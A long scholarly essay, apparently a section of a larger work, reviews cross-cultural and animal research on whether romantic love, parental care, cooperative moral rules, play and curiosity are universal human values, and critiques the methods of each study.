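If people can come to love a spouse their parents chose, love depends less on the form of marriage than many Westerners assume. For *Love Components in Free-Choice and Arranged Marriages Among Five Non-Western Populations*, Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues (2024) interviewed 598 married people from the Bhotiya in the Himalayas, the Igbo in Nigeria, the Kimeru in Kenya, the Meru in Tanzania and the Tsimane' in Bolivia.

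The interviewers used a short version of a questionnaire by the American psychologist Robert Sternberg. In Sternberg's theory, love has three components: intimacy (closeness and trust), passion (desire and excitement) and commitment (the decision to stay together). Participants heard 16 statements in their own language and answered on a scale from 1 (no love) to 3 (certain love).

Across the five populations combined, arranged and chosen marriages did not differ significantly on any component, but the results varied between populations. Bhotiya and Tsimane' who had chosen their spouses reported more intimacy, although among the Bhotiya the difference appeared only after about ten years of marriage. Meru wives in arranged marriages reported more intimacy and passion than those who had chosen their husbands. The Igbo and Kimeru showed no significant differences.

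These results count against the idea that arranged marriages are normally loveless, but they are poor evidence that arranged and non-arranged marriages are equally loving. No group averaged below 2.29 out of 3, and all 110 Bhotiya participants gave the maximum score for commitment. When nearly everyone scores near the top of a scale, it can hide large differences. Participants may also have given a visiting researcher the respectable answer, and the sample left out couples who had separated.

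"Arranged" is a loose category too. *Arranged and non-arranged marriages have similar reproductive outcomes in Nepal* notes that it can include marriages where parents chose alone and ones where they first got their child's approval. Someone who objects to being forced to marry might be fine with being introduced to a partner. Even if love grows equally well in arranged and non-arranged marriages, a person who values choosing for its own sake would still lose something by not choosing.

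### What a love scale can find

According to Stewart-Williams, Sorokowski's team has also surveyed ten small-scale, non-Western societies and found intimacy, passion and commitment in all of them, at similar strength. He takes this as further evidence that love is part of human nature. But the researchers had asked about those three things, so they may not have been able to find anything else.

The surveys could still have failed to find Sternberg's three components of love, which are intimacy, passion and commitment. If the theory were wrong for some population, answers to the passion questions might not cluster together, just as Tsimane' answers about personality did not form the Big Five. *Universality of the Triangular Theory of Love* reports that Sternberg's full questionnaire passed all three standard checks of measurement invariance in data from 7,332 people in 25 countries. *Validation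 of the Short Version (TLS-15) of the Triangular Love Scale (TLS-45)* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2023) reports similar success for a shorter version in 37 languages.

Statistical checks, however, cannot detect a component of love that the questionnaire leaves out. If a people saw love largely as shared work, respect for in-laws or religious duty, Sternberg's questionnaire would miss this, and his model could still fit their answers well. Western psychologists also disagree about what love consists of. One rival theory has six styles of love, including a playful and a practical one, and researchers have built more than 30 scales to measure love. The evidence from small-scale societies is weaker still, because answers to the simplified questionnaire in the five-population study were only moderately consistent with one another.

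A definition of love can also assume that love is universal. *Proximate and Ultimate Perspectives on Romantic Love* (Bode and Kushnick, 2021) reviews four influential definitions, one of which includes universality among love's five defining features. A better test would begin with what people in each society call love and what they think it requires. Jankowiak and Fischer called for such work in 1992. Sorokowski and de Munck now plan to combine records from 360 cultures with a survey of 100 countries and fieldwork among the Tsimane' and the Asmat of Papua, according to NCN, Poland's science funding agency.

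The scale studies therefore support the claim that people in very different societies recognize closeness, desire and commitment towards a partner, and report a good deal of each. They do not show whether people everywhere value these parts of a partnership most.

### Who looks after children

Parental care is a stronger candidate for the value core than romantic love. No society could last without it, and Jankowiak told WGBH that adults everywhere seem to kiss babies and small children. Mothers rarely do the work alone. The American anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued in *Mothers and Others* (2009) that human children take so many years and so much effort to raise that our ancestors needed help from grandmothers, older children, fathers and others.

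In *Who Keeps Children Alive?* (2008), Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed evidence from 45 populations. Losing a mother greatly endangered a young child, and in almost every population at least one other relative, though not always the same one, improved the child's chances of survival. Maternal grandmothers usually helped, but fathers had a clear effect in only about a third of the studies. Among the Mbendjele, hunter-gatherers in the Republic of Congo, Nikhil Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) observed infants receiving about nine hours of close contact and attentive care a day from up to fifteen people.

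People care for children in every society, but who provides the care varies. Many peoples would see a middle-class European mother alone with her baby all day as badly deprived. Helping kin is also a moral duty in many societies, so a grandmother who refused to help might be seen as doing wrong.

### Attachment and Keller's criticism

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby proposed that infants everywhere evolved to form strong bonds with the adults who protect them. Mary Ainsworth, who had studied mothers and babies in Uganda, later devised the Strange Situation, the standard test of these bonds. A mother briefly leaves her one-year-old in an unfamiliar room, and observers watch how the child reacts when she returns. A "secure" child seeks comfort and soon settles. An "avoidant" child ignores her, and a "resistant" child clings but stays upset.

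Marinus van IJzendoorn and Pieter Kroonenberg (1988) combined almost 2,000 of these classifications from eight countries. Secure attachment was the most common type in each country, and samples differed more within countries than between them. But most of the countries were rich, and none was in Africa.

The German psychologist Heidi Keller has made the best-known case against treating attachment theory as universal, including in *The Myth of Attachment Theory* (2021). She argues that its model of good care, in which one adult attends closely to a baby's individual signals, is a Western middle-class ideal. Among the Nso farmers she worked with in Cameroon, many people share the care of a baby, and mothers want a calm child who will go to anyone. Her colleague Hiltrud Otto found that many Nso one-year-olds let a stranger pick them up without distress, which an observer trained on American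 children might see as a sign that something is wrong. Nso women who watched films of German mothers disapproved of how they handled their babies.

Defenders of attachment theory reply that a child can attach to several people, and that a carer can respond sensitively by holding a baby as well as by talking to it. To test whether mothers share the theory's ideal of sensitive care, Judi Mesman and colleagues (2016) asked 751 mothers from 26 cultural groups to sort statements about maternal behaviour by how well each described the ideal mother. In every group, the mothers' ideal strongly resembled the sensitive mother of attachment theory, though the resemblance was somewhat weaker among mothers who were rural, poor or had many children.

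This is some of the best evidence that people in different cultures value the same thing in family life, because it records what mothers approve of as well as what they do. It has the same weakness as the love scales, since attachment researchers wrote the statements. Keller's criticism weakens the theory's account of how to raise a child more than it weakens the claim that children need dependable carers, which she does not deny. A Nso mother and a German mother could agree that a baby should feel safe and still strongly disapprove of how the other cares for her baby.

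### Infanticide and selective neglect

Parents who kill or abandon their children are the hardest cases for the claim that parental care is a universal value. In a sample of 60 societies, the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found mentions of infanticide in 39. Most of the recorded reasons were that the child was not the husband's, that it was deformed or very ill, or that the mother could not raise it, for example because she had twins or no man to support her.

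In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argued that such cases do not show that maternal love is a cultural invention. She thinks mothers evolved to make their commitment to a newborn depend on its prospects and on how much help they can expect, and that attachment then grows with contact. Her most telling evidence comes from a charity hospital in nineteenth-century Paris, which began requiring some poor mothers to stay with their babies for eight days after birth. The share who later abandoned their babies fell from 24% to 10%, although the mothers were no less poor.

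If Hrdy is right, parents share a capacity for devotion but do not extend it to every child. Many societies delay naming a baby or recognizing it as a person, so people who cherish children may disagree about whether a newborn is a child yet. This is a large difference in the scope of their concern, because anyone who considers infanticide murder would see it as more than a local variation in child care.

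In *Death Without Weeping* (1992), a study of a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil, Nancy Scheper-Hughes reported that mothers kept an emotional distance from babies who seemed too weak to live, gave them less food and care, and showed little grief when they died. The women she interviewed had on average 9.5 pregnancies and lost 3.5 children. She concluded that mother love as middle-class people understand it depends on being able to expect children to survive.

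Marilyn Nations and Linda-Anne Rebhun disputed this picture in 1988, after Scheper-Hughes had published the core of her argument. They worked with poor mothers elsewhere in north-eastern Brazil and found that the mothers went to great lengths to get treatment for sick children, but that clinics often failed them. The mothers also believed that a dead child became an angel, and that tears would wet its wings and keep it from reaching heaven. A mother who did not cry might therefore be grieving in the way she thought best for her child.

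Their reply is a good reason not to infer indifference from a lack of tears, but it does not account for the neglect that Scheper-Hughes saw. She reported evidence that such detachment could be reversed. She once nursed a starving boy whose mother had given up on him, and after he recovered, mother and son became close. When she wrote about the shantytown again in 2013, far fewer babies were dying, women were having fewer children, and mothers expected each child to live.

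## Moral rules found in coded ethnographies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies for moral judgments to find out whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour, including helping kin. Brown had mostly listed shared practices rather than shared moral judgments. Curry and his colleagues point out that Brown's book contains no data, and they treat its claims about universal moral notions as hypotheses.

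### Seven problems of cooperation

Their theory, *morality as cooperation*, holds that moral rules are solutions to problems that arise wherever people live together. It draws on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is another's loss. In a non-zero-sum game both can gain, but they often have to overcome some obstacle first. Curry and colleagues derive seven rules from such games:

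- **Help your family.** Relatives share genes, so genes that lead an animal to help its relatives can spread if the help does enough good for what it costs.
- **Help your group.** People who would gain by acting together must settle on the same plan, and shared customs and loyalties make this easier.
- **Reciprocate.** Anyone can accept a favour and never return it. Cheating stops paying if people help only those who help them, and retaliate against those who don't.
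- **Be brave, and defer to superiors.** Rivals can avoid a costly fight if each displays its strength and the weaker one gives way. This solution produces two rules, one for each side.
- **Divide fairly.** Rivals can also split what they are competing for. If they are equally powerful, they should end up with equal shares.
- **Respect property.** Finally, they can leave the thing with whoever had it first.

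The theory predicts that people in every society will consider all seven behaviours good, and will condemn one only when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank.

### Sixty societies read by hand

The researchers used the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies indexed by topic. They chose its standard sample of 60 societies, which anthropologists had designed to represent the world's regions and limit Galton's problem. For each society, the archive had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704.

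Curry and Mullins each read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. Words such as "duty" and "virtue" counted as approval, and so did a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights". A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes agreed moderately well overall but poorly on fairness. The third coder had counted every kind of sharing as fairness, while Curry and Mullins wanted only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed.

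Curry and colleagues found 962 moral judgments, 961 of them favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not intimidated by others. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. The researchers therefore think admiration for a show of dominance overrode the usual rule.

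The coders found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, but of fair division in only nine. The average society had 4.4 of the seven rules, and each rule was about as common in one region as in another. Curry said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Seven moral rules found all around the world*, that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code".

The results support the weaker claim that when ethnographers recorded a judgment about one of these behaviours, it was almost always favourable. Most of the missing rules probably existed but went unreported. The coders found only one rule each among the Somali and the Khasi of India, and it is hard to believe that either people has only one. They also tended to find more rules in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. Still, a missing judgment is not evidence of approval, and the coders found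 none about fair division in 51 of the 60 societies.

Counting a bare mention as approval also biased the results towards agreement, but that can't explain why the coders found no people who think it wrong to help their families.

### 256 societies read by machine

Hand coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, tried counting words instead. With help from five colleagues, they listed words and phrases associated with each rule, such as "clan" for family and "split the difference" for fairness. They expanded the lists with WordNet, a database of related English words, and then removed the errors this introduced, such as treating "member" as a part of the male body as well as someone who belongs to a group.

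They then calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics came from each list. The paragraphs covered the original 60 societies and 196 others. To estimate how many societies had each rule, they used the hand-coded paragraphs to work out which percentages indicated that a rule was present.

| Rule | Hand coding, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, other 196 |
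|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocate | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Be brave | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Defer to superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Divide fairly | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The figures for bravery are not directly comparable because the dictionary also counted generosity. For the other rules, the dictionary mostly overcounted. Alfano and colleagues report that it agreed with the hand coding on about 80% of paragraphs, but high agreement is easy to reach because any given rule is absent from most paragraphs. The hand coders found the family rule in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs, so answering "no" every time would have been right 94% of the time. The dictionary flagged 579 paragraphs for that rule, of which 110 were correct. After correcting for chance, Alfano and colleagues found only slight to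 fair agreement on every rule.

The dictionary method also can't distinguish praise from blame, because a paragraph condemning loyalty to one's family would get the same score as one praising it. So the larger study does not replicate the smaller one's most important result, that the judgments were favourable. Alfano and colleagues argue that the dictionary probably produces similar errors in both groups of societies, so the rules should be about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60. That is reasonable, but the comparison mainly measures how often ethnographers discuss these seven topics.

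Alfano and colleagues found only minor differences between regions, which accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in any score. But most paragraphs had no words from a given list, and with such noisy data no regional difference could have accounted for much of the variation. The averages sometimes differed a great deal, as with words associated with heroism, which made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones.

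*MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the same 2,436 paragraphs. With one of the two prompts, the model matched the hand coding more closely than the dictionary did for six of the seven rules. Software still can't recover information that the ethnographers left out.

### What the researchers did not look for

Both studies looked only for the seven behaviours that the theory had picked out, so they could test whether each was universal but could not discover others. Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023), in *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, used a different list of five kinds of norm. They searched documents on 131 mostly non-industrial societies for violations, and found adultery in 59% of the documents but cowardice in war in only 7%. Longer documents contained more evidence of punishment, so here too the results depended partly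 on how much the ethnographer wrote.

People in many societies care intensely about sexual fidelity, but it is not one of the seven rules. Garfield and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 53 of 116 societies condemned extramarital sex for everyone, and another 50 condemned it for women but allowed it for men.

In one of four commentaries published with the 2019 study in *Current Anthropology*, the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that morality covers much more than cooperation. He thought that people everywhere care about how others treat the dead, and that people who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig do not object to him for being a bad cooperator. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave another example, the Indian prohibition on killing cows. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly objects that the cooperation theory neglects disgust,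 which the rival moral foundations theory includes under purity.

Curry and colleagues replied that much of sexual morality may turn out to be cooperation about sex. On this view, rules against incest protect kin, and adultery breaks an agreement between spouses. They also suggested that Hindus may regard cows as family or as symbols of group identity. Bloom had also asked what evidence would count against the theory. These replies make his question more pressing, because it is hard to think of a taboo that could not count as cooperation if a cow can count as kin.

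The same problem affects the exceptions that Alfano and colleagues found in the larger archive. Some Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle, and some Pashtun encouraged their children to steal from other houses. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung of southern Africa had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and their heroes were healers. Alfano and colleagues think one of the seven rules is competing with another in such cases. This is plausible for daring thefts, which display courage, but the ethnographer who described the !Kung did not mention a competing rule.

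People could agree on all seven rules without agreeing on much else that they value. The philosopher David Wong pointed out in his commentary that people's ideals of a worthwhile life often include things other than cooperation, such as personal freedom or the beauty of a well-performed ritual. Curry and colleagues agree that many human goals are not cooperative, and say that the most fulfilling life would presumably achieve those too.

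### Whom the rules serve

Some of the seven rules can support domination. Deference is the clearest case, since it requires the weaker party to give way. One ethnographer listed obedience and submissiveness among the qualities of the ideal Zulu man or woman. In their reply to the commentaries, Curry and colleagues suggest that deference to elders may explain why people condemn couples who elope, and why some consider it honourable to punish them. Respect for property can be just as harsh. Curry and colleagues observe that societies vary in who may own what, and that in some, people own each other. A slaveholder who demands the return of a runaway is appealing to respect for property.

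Group loyalty, like the ethnocentrism on Brown's list, can set peoples against each other. The coders counted going to war for one's own group as an example of group loyalty. The rule also does not specify who belongs to the group.

The economist Herbert Gintis, who welcomed the study, argued in his commentary that early humans kept their leaders weak. Once people had lethal weapons, any man could kill a sleeping bully, so leaders had to persuade others to follow them. Following a persuasive leader is very different from submitting to a king, but both would count as deference in the study.

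The archive also contains little evidence of whether the people at the bottom of a society agreed with its morals. Alfano and colleagues note that it is organized by society, so researchers cannot use it to compare the morals of men and women, rich and poor, or old and young. When Bloom mentioned anarchists who reject deference and utilitarians who deny any special duty to kin, Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for such views and found none. But an ethnographer summarizing a people's morals could easily leave out dissenters, so agreement between societies is only weak evidence of a shared core of values.

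### When the rules conflict

The hand coders recorded only whether a society had each rule, and could not measure how strongly people held it. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. Some seemed to put family before the group, while others seemed to put the group first. Some peoples felt an overwhelming obligation to take revenge, while others thought it more important to keep the group united. Revenge and returning favours both counted as reciprocity, but in earlier data that Curry and colleagues cite, only 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge.

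The coders' instructions described helping kin and fairness in ways that can conflict. Giving your family preferential treatment was an example of helping kin, while fair division meant dividing the spoils without favouritism. A fisherman who gives his brother the largest share of a joint catch therefore follows the first rule and breaks the second. The coders noted 18 conflicts between rules, 14 of which involved family. None were between family and fairness, perhaps because the coders had found so few examples of fairness.

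Wong gives a case from Chinese philosophy in which duty to kin conflicts with public justice. A son knows that his father has stolen a sheep. Confucius held that the son should not report him to the authorities. Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict, which suggests that the son should report the theft. Neither philosopher denied that sons have duties to their fathers or that stealing is wrong, so a coder would have found both rules in both men's work. But the owner of the sheep may never learn who took it if people follow Confucius, whereas Xunzi's view means that a father cannot count on his son's silence.

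The theory implies that the larger form of cooperation should win, but this does not settle the case, because a supporter of Xunzi could say that the whole community depends on honest testimony, and a supporter of Confucius that it depends on loyal families. Smith and Kurzban also doubt that people judge this way. They point out that most people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, although saving five would seem to be the larger form of cooperation. Curry and colleagues replied that moral rules prescribe actions in particular circumstances and do not require people to calculate the best overall result. That may well be how people think, but then we can't use the size of the benefit to predict whether they will expect the son to speak.

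## Play and curiosity in observed behaviour

Evidence about moral rules depends heavily on what ethnographers chose to write down, but researchers can observe play and curiosity more directly, including in animals and in babies who cannot yet speak. Both plausibly belong to the value core because people seem to pursue them for their own sake, and Brown counted play among the absolute universals.

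### How to recognize play

People usually decide that a dog is playing because it behaves as they do when they play. The American psychologist Gordon Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, points out that this method is little use with turtles or fish. He proposed five criteria, and counts a behaviour as play only if it meets all of them:

- It does not fully serve its usual purpose. A kitten that pounces on a leaf gets nothing to eat.
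- The animal does it voluntarily, for pleasure or for its own sake.
- It differs from the serious version. The animal may exaggerate it, leave out the last steps, or do it at an unusually early age.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigidly fixed way.
- It begins when the animal is well fed, healthy and not under serious stress.

The second criterion doesn't require proof that the animal feels pleasure, which would be hard to establish in a turtle. By these standards, a Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington played. She grabbed old shoes and shook them without trying to eat them, and played tug-of-war with her favourite keeper. Kangaroos, parrots and ravens play too, and *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses, Octopus bimaculoides* (2025) cites evidence of play in reptiles, fish and even insects.

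The criteria also cover much of what people do. Burghardt's own examples include doodling, gourmet cooking and a baby's attempts to walk. This breadth helps researchers trace how old play is, but it makes "play" a very abstract good, since someone who loves cooking may have no interest in wrestling. Even in animals, play may not be a single thing. Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, distinguish running and jumping alone, handling objects, and playing with others, and they say researchers have not settled how these are related.

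### Rats that chirp and hide

The best-studied kind of play is the rough-and-tumble play of young rats, which chase, pounce on and pin each other. As they play, they make short chirps at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his colleague Jeffrey Burgdorf wondered whether the chirps were related to laughter, so they tickled some rats. They describe the results in *Laughing Rats?* (2010), a reprint of a 1999 article.

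The rats chirped far more when tickled than when left alone, and those that had played most with other rats tended to chirp most. They also sought out tickling. When the researchers placed a hand in the far corner of a box and tickled each young rat that approached, the rats took an average of 19 seconds to reach it on the first trial and 7 seconds by the fifth. Fifteen minutes of tickling reduced how much pairs of rats then played together, but a vibrating pillow did not, which suggests that the rats treated the hand as a playmate and not just as a source of pleasant sensation. Bright light and the smell of a cat sharply reduced the chirping, as Burghardt's fifth criterion would predict.

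Panksepp and Burgdorf had more trouble persuading other scientists to call this laughter. *Nature* rejected their paper in 1997, after one reviewer called the idea interesting and the experiments rather bad. Later work supports their view that the chirps express something positive. In *Rat 50 kHz calls reflect graded tickling-induced positive emotion*, Hinchcliffe, Mendl and Robinson (2020) found that rats that called more also scored higher on a separate test of how good the experience had been for them. Some rats liked tickling much more than others. People laugh when tickled whether or not they enjoy it, so the rats' calls may be a better measure of enjoyment than human laughter is.

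In a 2010 interview with the *American Journal of Play*, *Science of the Brain as a Gateway to Understanding Play*, Panksepp argued that mammals share a system for play in the old parts of the brain beneath the cortex. When electrical stimulation of the same region produced the same emotional behaviour in different species, and animals would work to get or avoid the stimulation, he concluded that the system was a product of evolution and that the animals felt something when it was active. Many neuroscientists resisted the conclusion about feelings. The location is less controversial, because rats still play after surgeons remove the cortex. In *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray* (2023), Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues found that shutting down one region of the midbrain impaired both play and ticklishness.

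Rats can also learn a game with roles. NeuroCure's *Rats play hide and seek* (2019) summarizes a Berlin experiment in which a closed box signalled that the rat would seek and an open box signalled that it would hide. The experimenter tickled the rat at the end of each round. Rats squealed when they found the experimenter but stayed quiet while hiding, and after the experimenter found them they often ran off and hid again, which postponed the tickling. This is good evidence that they enjoyed more than the reward. It does not show that rats play hide and seek with each other, since people taught them the game and nobody had checked whether wild rats take turns.

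If rats, ravens and perhaps octopuses play, no human culture invented play, and it would be very surprising to find a people unable to do it. But rats don't judge whether play is worthwhile. *Nuancing 'Emotional' Social Play* reports that researchers have done little work even on which emotions drive play between animals.

### Children's play and adults' opinion of it

The psychologist Peter Gray gives the most enthusiastic account of play in foraging societies. His *Play as a Foundation for Hunter-Gatherer Social Existence* (2009) draws on a survey of a small group of anthropologists who had lived with hunter-gatherers. The anthropologists reported that children were free to play for most of the day, usually in groups of mixed ages and without adults in charge. Gray thinks hunter-gatherers also encouraged play and humour among adults, because a playful group is harder for one person to dominate.

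The survey relied on a few people's memories, and foraging societies vary. Hadza children in Tanzania, for example, collect a good deal of their own food. More systematic observation suggests that children play a lot in very different places, although less than Gray's account implies. *Games and enculturation* (Leisterer-Peoples, Ross and colleagues, 2021) cites recent studies in which children in both small foraging groups and Western populations spent 25–30% of their time playing.

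The anthropologist David Lancy studied play among the Kpelle, rice farmers in Liberia, for *Playing on the Mother-Ground* (1996). The title refers to the open space where children play while adults work nearby and watch them. Kpelle adults were content to let children play because it kept them occupied, but did not think it was their job to join in. Lancy later argued that outside the modern middle class, mothers rarely play with their small children, and that many peoples would find the idea odd.

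In *The Cultural Construction of Play* (2007), Suzanne Gaskins, Wendy Haight and Lancy compared three parental attitudes to play. Middle-class parents in the United States and Taiwan *cultivate* it by buying toys and taking part. The Kpelle *accept* it. Yucatec Maya parents in Mexico *curtail* it because they think children should spend their time on useful work. Children play in all of these places, but the Maya parents do not endorse play as the American parents do.

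The amount of play varies as well. Carolyn Pope Edwards (2000) reanalysed an earlier team's observations from the 1950s of children aged three to ten in six communities. Children in the Kenyan and Indian communities played least, and those in Okinawa and New England played most. Differences in how much work parents expected of children explain at least part of the variation.

Whether play belongs in the value core therefore depends on whether children's preferences count. Children nearly everywhere want to play, and they keep playing even when adults would prefer them to do chores such as fetching water. If only adults' considered opinions count, the case for including play is much weaker, and an adult who sees play as idleness might leave other people little time for it.

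### Games of skill, chance and strategy

Games are one kind of play, and their rules make them easier to compare than play in general. Roberts, Arth and Bush (1959), in *Games in Culture*, defined a game as organized play with competition, two or more sides, agreed rules and a way of deciding who wins. They sorted games by what mainly determines the winner. Wrestling and races are games of physical skill, chess is a game of strategy, and dice games are games of chance.

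Games of physical skill were the most widespread type. Many societies seemed to lack games of strategy or chance, and a few seemed to have no games at all. Gray writes that Roberts and his colleagues later concluded that the only peoples without any competitive games were hunter-gatherers.

Roberts, Arth and Bush classed top-spinning, string figures and swimming for fun as "amusements" rather than games because nobody wins, so a society with no games by their definition might still play a great deal. Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues object that many later researchers adopted the same definition and so ignored cooperative and solitary games. The older studies are therefore evidence that competition is not universal in play, but they are not evidence against play itself being universal.

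Types of game also seemed to go with types of society. Games of strategy were more common where there were social classes and more levels of political authority. To explain this, Roberts and the psychologist Brian Sutton-Smith proposed that the way adults train children creates inner conflicts, and that games let children work through these conflicts safely while learning something their society needs. Strict training in obedience, for example, would draw children to games of strategy, in which they can give the orders. Roberts, Sutton-Smith and Kendon (1963) call this the *conflict-enculturation hypothesis*.

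The idea is ingenious, but correlations between societies are weak support for it. Board games, kingship and social classes all spread along trade routes and with armies. Because of this shared spread (Galton's problem), the same pattern could appear even if childhood had no effect.

Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues dealt with this problem more carefully, using a family tree of languages to allow for common descent. They studied 168 traditional games from 25 peoples who speak Austronesian languages, a family that stretches across the Pacific, and classed 85 as competitive, 60 as cooperative and 23 as solitary.

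Researchers expected more cooperative games among peoples who fought outsiders, hunted together or had little social inequality. Among peoples who often fought other ethnic groups, the odds that a game was cooperative rather than competitive were about twice as high. Where violence within the community was frequent, the odds were less than half as high. Cooperative games were also more common among peoples who hunted in groups on land, but not among those who fished in groups, although many of the peoples studied depended on the sea for food. Social inequality was not clearly related to whether games were cooperative.

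These results are tentative. Eleven of the 25 peoples contributed three games or fewer, and the links with war and hunting both became less certain when the researchers considered them together. "Cooperative" is also a slightly misleading label, because 45 of the 60 cooperative games pitted one team against another and only seven had no opponent. A people that plays such team games may value loyalty to its own side more than harmony.

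The lack of a link with inequality is surprising because studies of single societies had suggested one. Leisterer-Peoples and colleagues cite observations from the Central African Republic, where children of the egalitarian Aka foragers mostly pretended to do adult work, while their Ngandu neighbours, who have more differences in rank, played more competitive games. They also cite research on a small Inuit community in Alaska, whose games reflected its dislike of aggression. But the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, whom anthropologists often describe as egalitarian, adopted strategy games from their neighbours and made one of their own games competitive.

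The Ju/'hoansi example also suggests that people can often enjoy another culture's form of play. Chess spread from India through Persia to Europe, and football now has devoted players almost everywhere. A child who moves to another country may play the local games within a week. So the vagueness of "play" as a shared good may matter less than that of "marriage".

### Curiosity without a reward

Curiosity is a drive to gain information that has no immediate use. It overlaps with play, and *Are These Cats Playing?* notes that the first comprehensive text on animal play included curiosity as one of nine kinds of play. Unlike a player, who can happily repeat a familiar game, a curious animal loses interest once it has found out what it wanted to know.

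Animals often explore to find food or a mate, which is not curiosity in this sense. This complicates the view that Panksepp's SEEKING system is the source of curiosity. Emotion Researcher's *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications* lists SEEKING and PLAY among the brain systems whose stimulation is rewarding, but SEEKING also drives animals to search for things they need.

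Experiments give better evidence of curiosity when finding something out has no practical benefit. In 1953 the psychologist Robert Butler put rhesus monkeys in a closed box with two small doors of different colours. A monkey that pushed the correct door could look out at the laboratory for 30 seconds. The monkeys learned which colour to choose and kept working with the view as their only reward. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka offered monkeys a choice between a symbol that revealed whether a large or small drink was coming and one that revealed nothing. The monkeys preferred the informative symbol, although choosing it did not change which drink they got.

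Some kinds of animals are more curious than others. When Stephen Glickman and Richard Sroges (1966) gave unfamiliar objects to more than 200 zoo animals, primates and carnivores investigated the objects much more than reptiles did.

Human babies show a similar drive within months of birth. Robert Fantz found in 1964 that infants looked less and less at a pattern they had already seen and turned to new ones. Their interest in novelty has limits, however. In a 2012 study by Celeste Kidd and colleagues, babies of seven and eight months were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were either very predictable or very surprising.

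Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed eleven-month-olds seemingly impossible events. Babies who had seen a toy appear to pass through a wall tended to bang it on the table afterwards, as if to test whether it was solid, while those who had seen one appear to float tended to drop it. This is stronger evidence of curiosity than looking alone, because the babies chose actions that suited what had puzzled them.

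These laboratories were all American, so the infant studies by themselves provide little evidence about babies elsewhere. The case for a universal capacity rests more on evidence from both very young babies, who have had little time to learn their culture's attitudes, and other primates, which have no such attitudes.

### Who asks why

In *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013) examined how often young children ask other people for information in four communities: the Garifuna in Belize, the Logoli in Kenya, the Newars in Nepal and Samoans in American Samoa. In 1978 and 1979, observers had visited 96 children aged three or five. At each visit they wrote down the first thing the child said or did to someone else, which gave 2,705 utterances.

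Gauvain and colleagues compared children's questions in four communities, including the Logoli, with published transcripts of four American children. Questions that sought information made up 10.0% of utterances in the four communities and 13.3% among the Americans, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 12 of the 269 questions in the four communities (4.5%) asked for an explanation, compared with about 24% among the Americans. The Logoli children asked for no explanations.

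Gauvain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the children asked few explanatory questions. Most mothers in the four communities said that children should be obedient and respectful, and a child who asks a parent "why?" may seem to be challenging an order. Only two of the 12 explanatory questions were put to a parent. The second reason is that children worked alongside adults from an early age and could see for themselves how most things were done.

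Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap between Western children and others. The American sample was only four children, and critics of the original study doubted that they were typical even of the United States. A 1933 study that Gauvain and colleagues cite classed only 8% of children's questions as explanatory, although some of those children were too young to ask why. The settings also differed. The American children were usually at home with their mothers, while children in the other communities were mostly with other children and addressed only 27% of their questions to a parent. British girls in another study asked far more questions at home than at nursery school, so the people around a child have a large effect on how many questions the child asks.

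In *Cultural Change, Human Activity, and Cognitive Development*, Gauvain and Munroe connect "why" questions with features of industrial life, which were more common in the Samoan and Garifuna communities. But Newar children asked seven of the twelve explanatory questions, including three from one boy who heard customers asking questions all day in his father's shop. With so few cases, one talkative child can change the pattern. The difference may also be temporary if Gauvain is right that globalization is spreading the conditions that lead young children to ask why, an argument presented in Child and Family Blog's *In traditional societies, globalisation could transform children's learning*.

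Logoli children may have been just as curious as other children. They asked what was happening, where people were and what others wanted, and may have wondered about much that they did not say aloud. But the study suggests that adults can discourage one way of satisfying curiosity so thoroughly that observers hardly ever hear children use it.

### Whether people think curiosity is good

Butler's monkeys wanted to look out of the box, but wanting something is different from endorsing it. People can judge their own desires and may decide that a strong, natural one is a weakness. Animals and infants cannot make that judgment, so experiments on them cannot reveal it.

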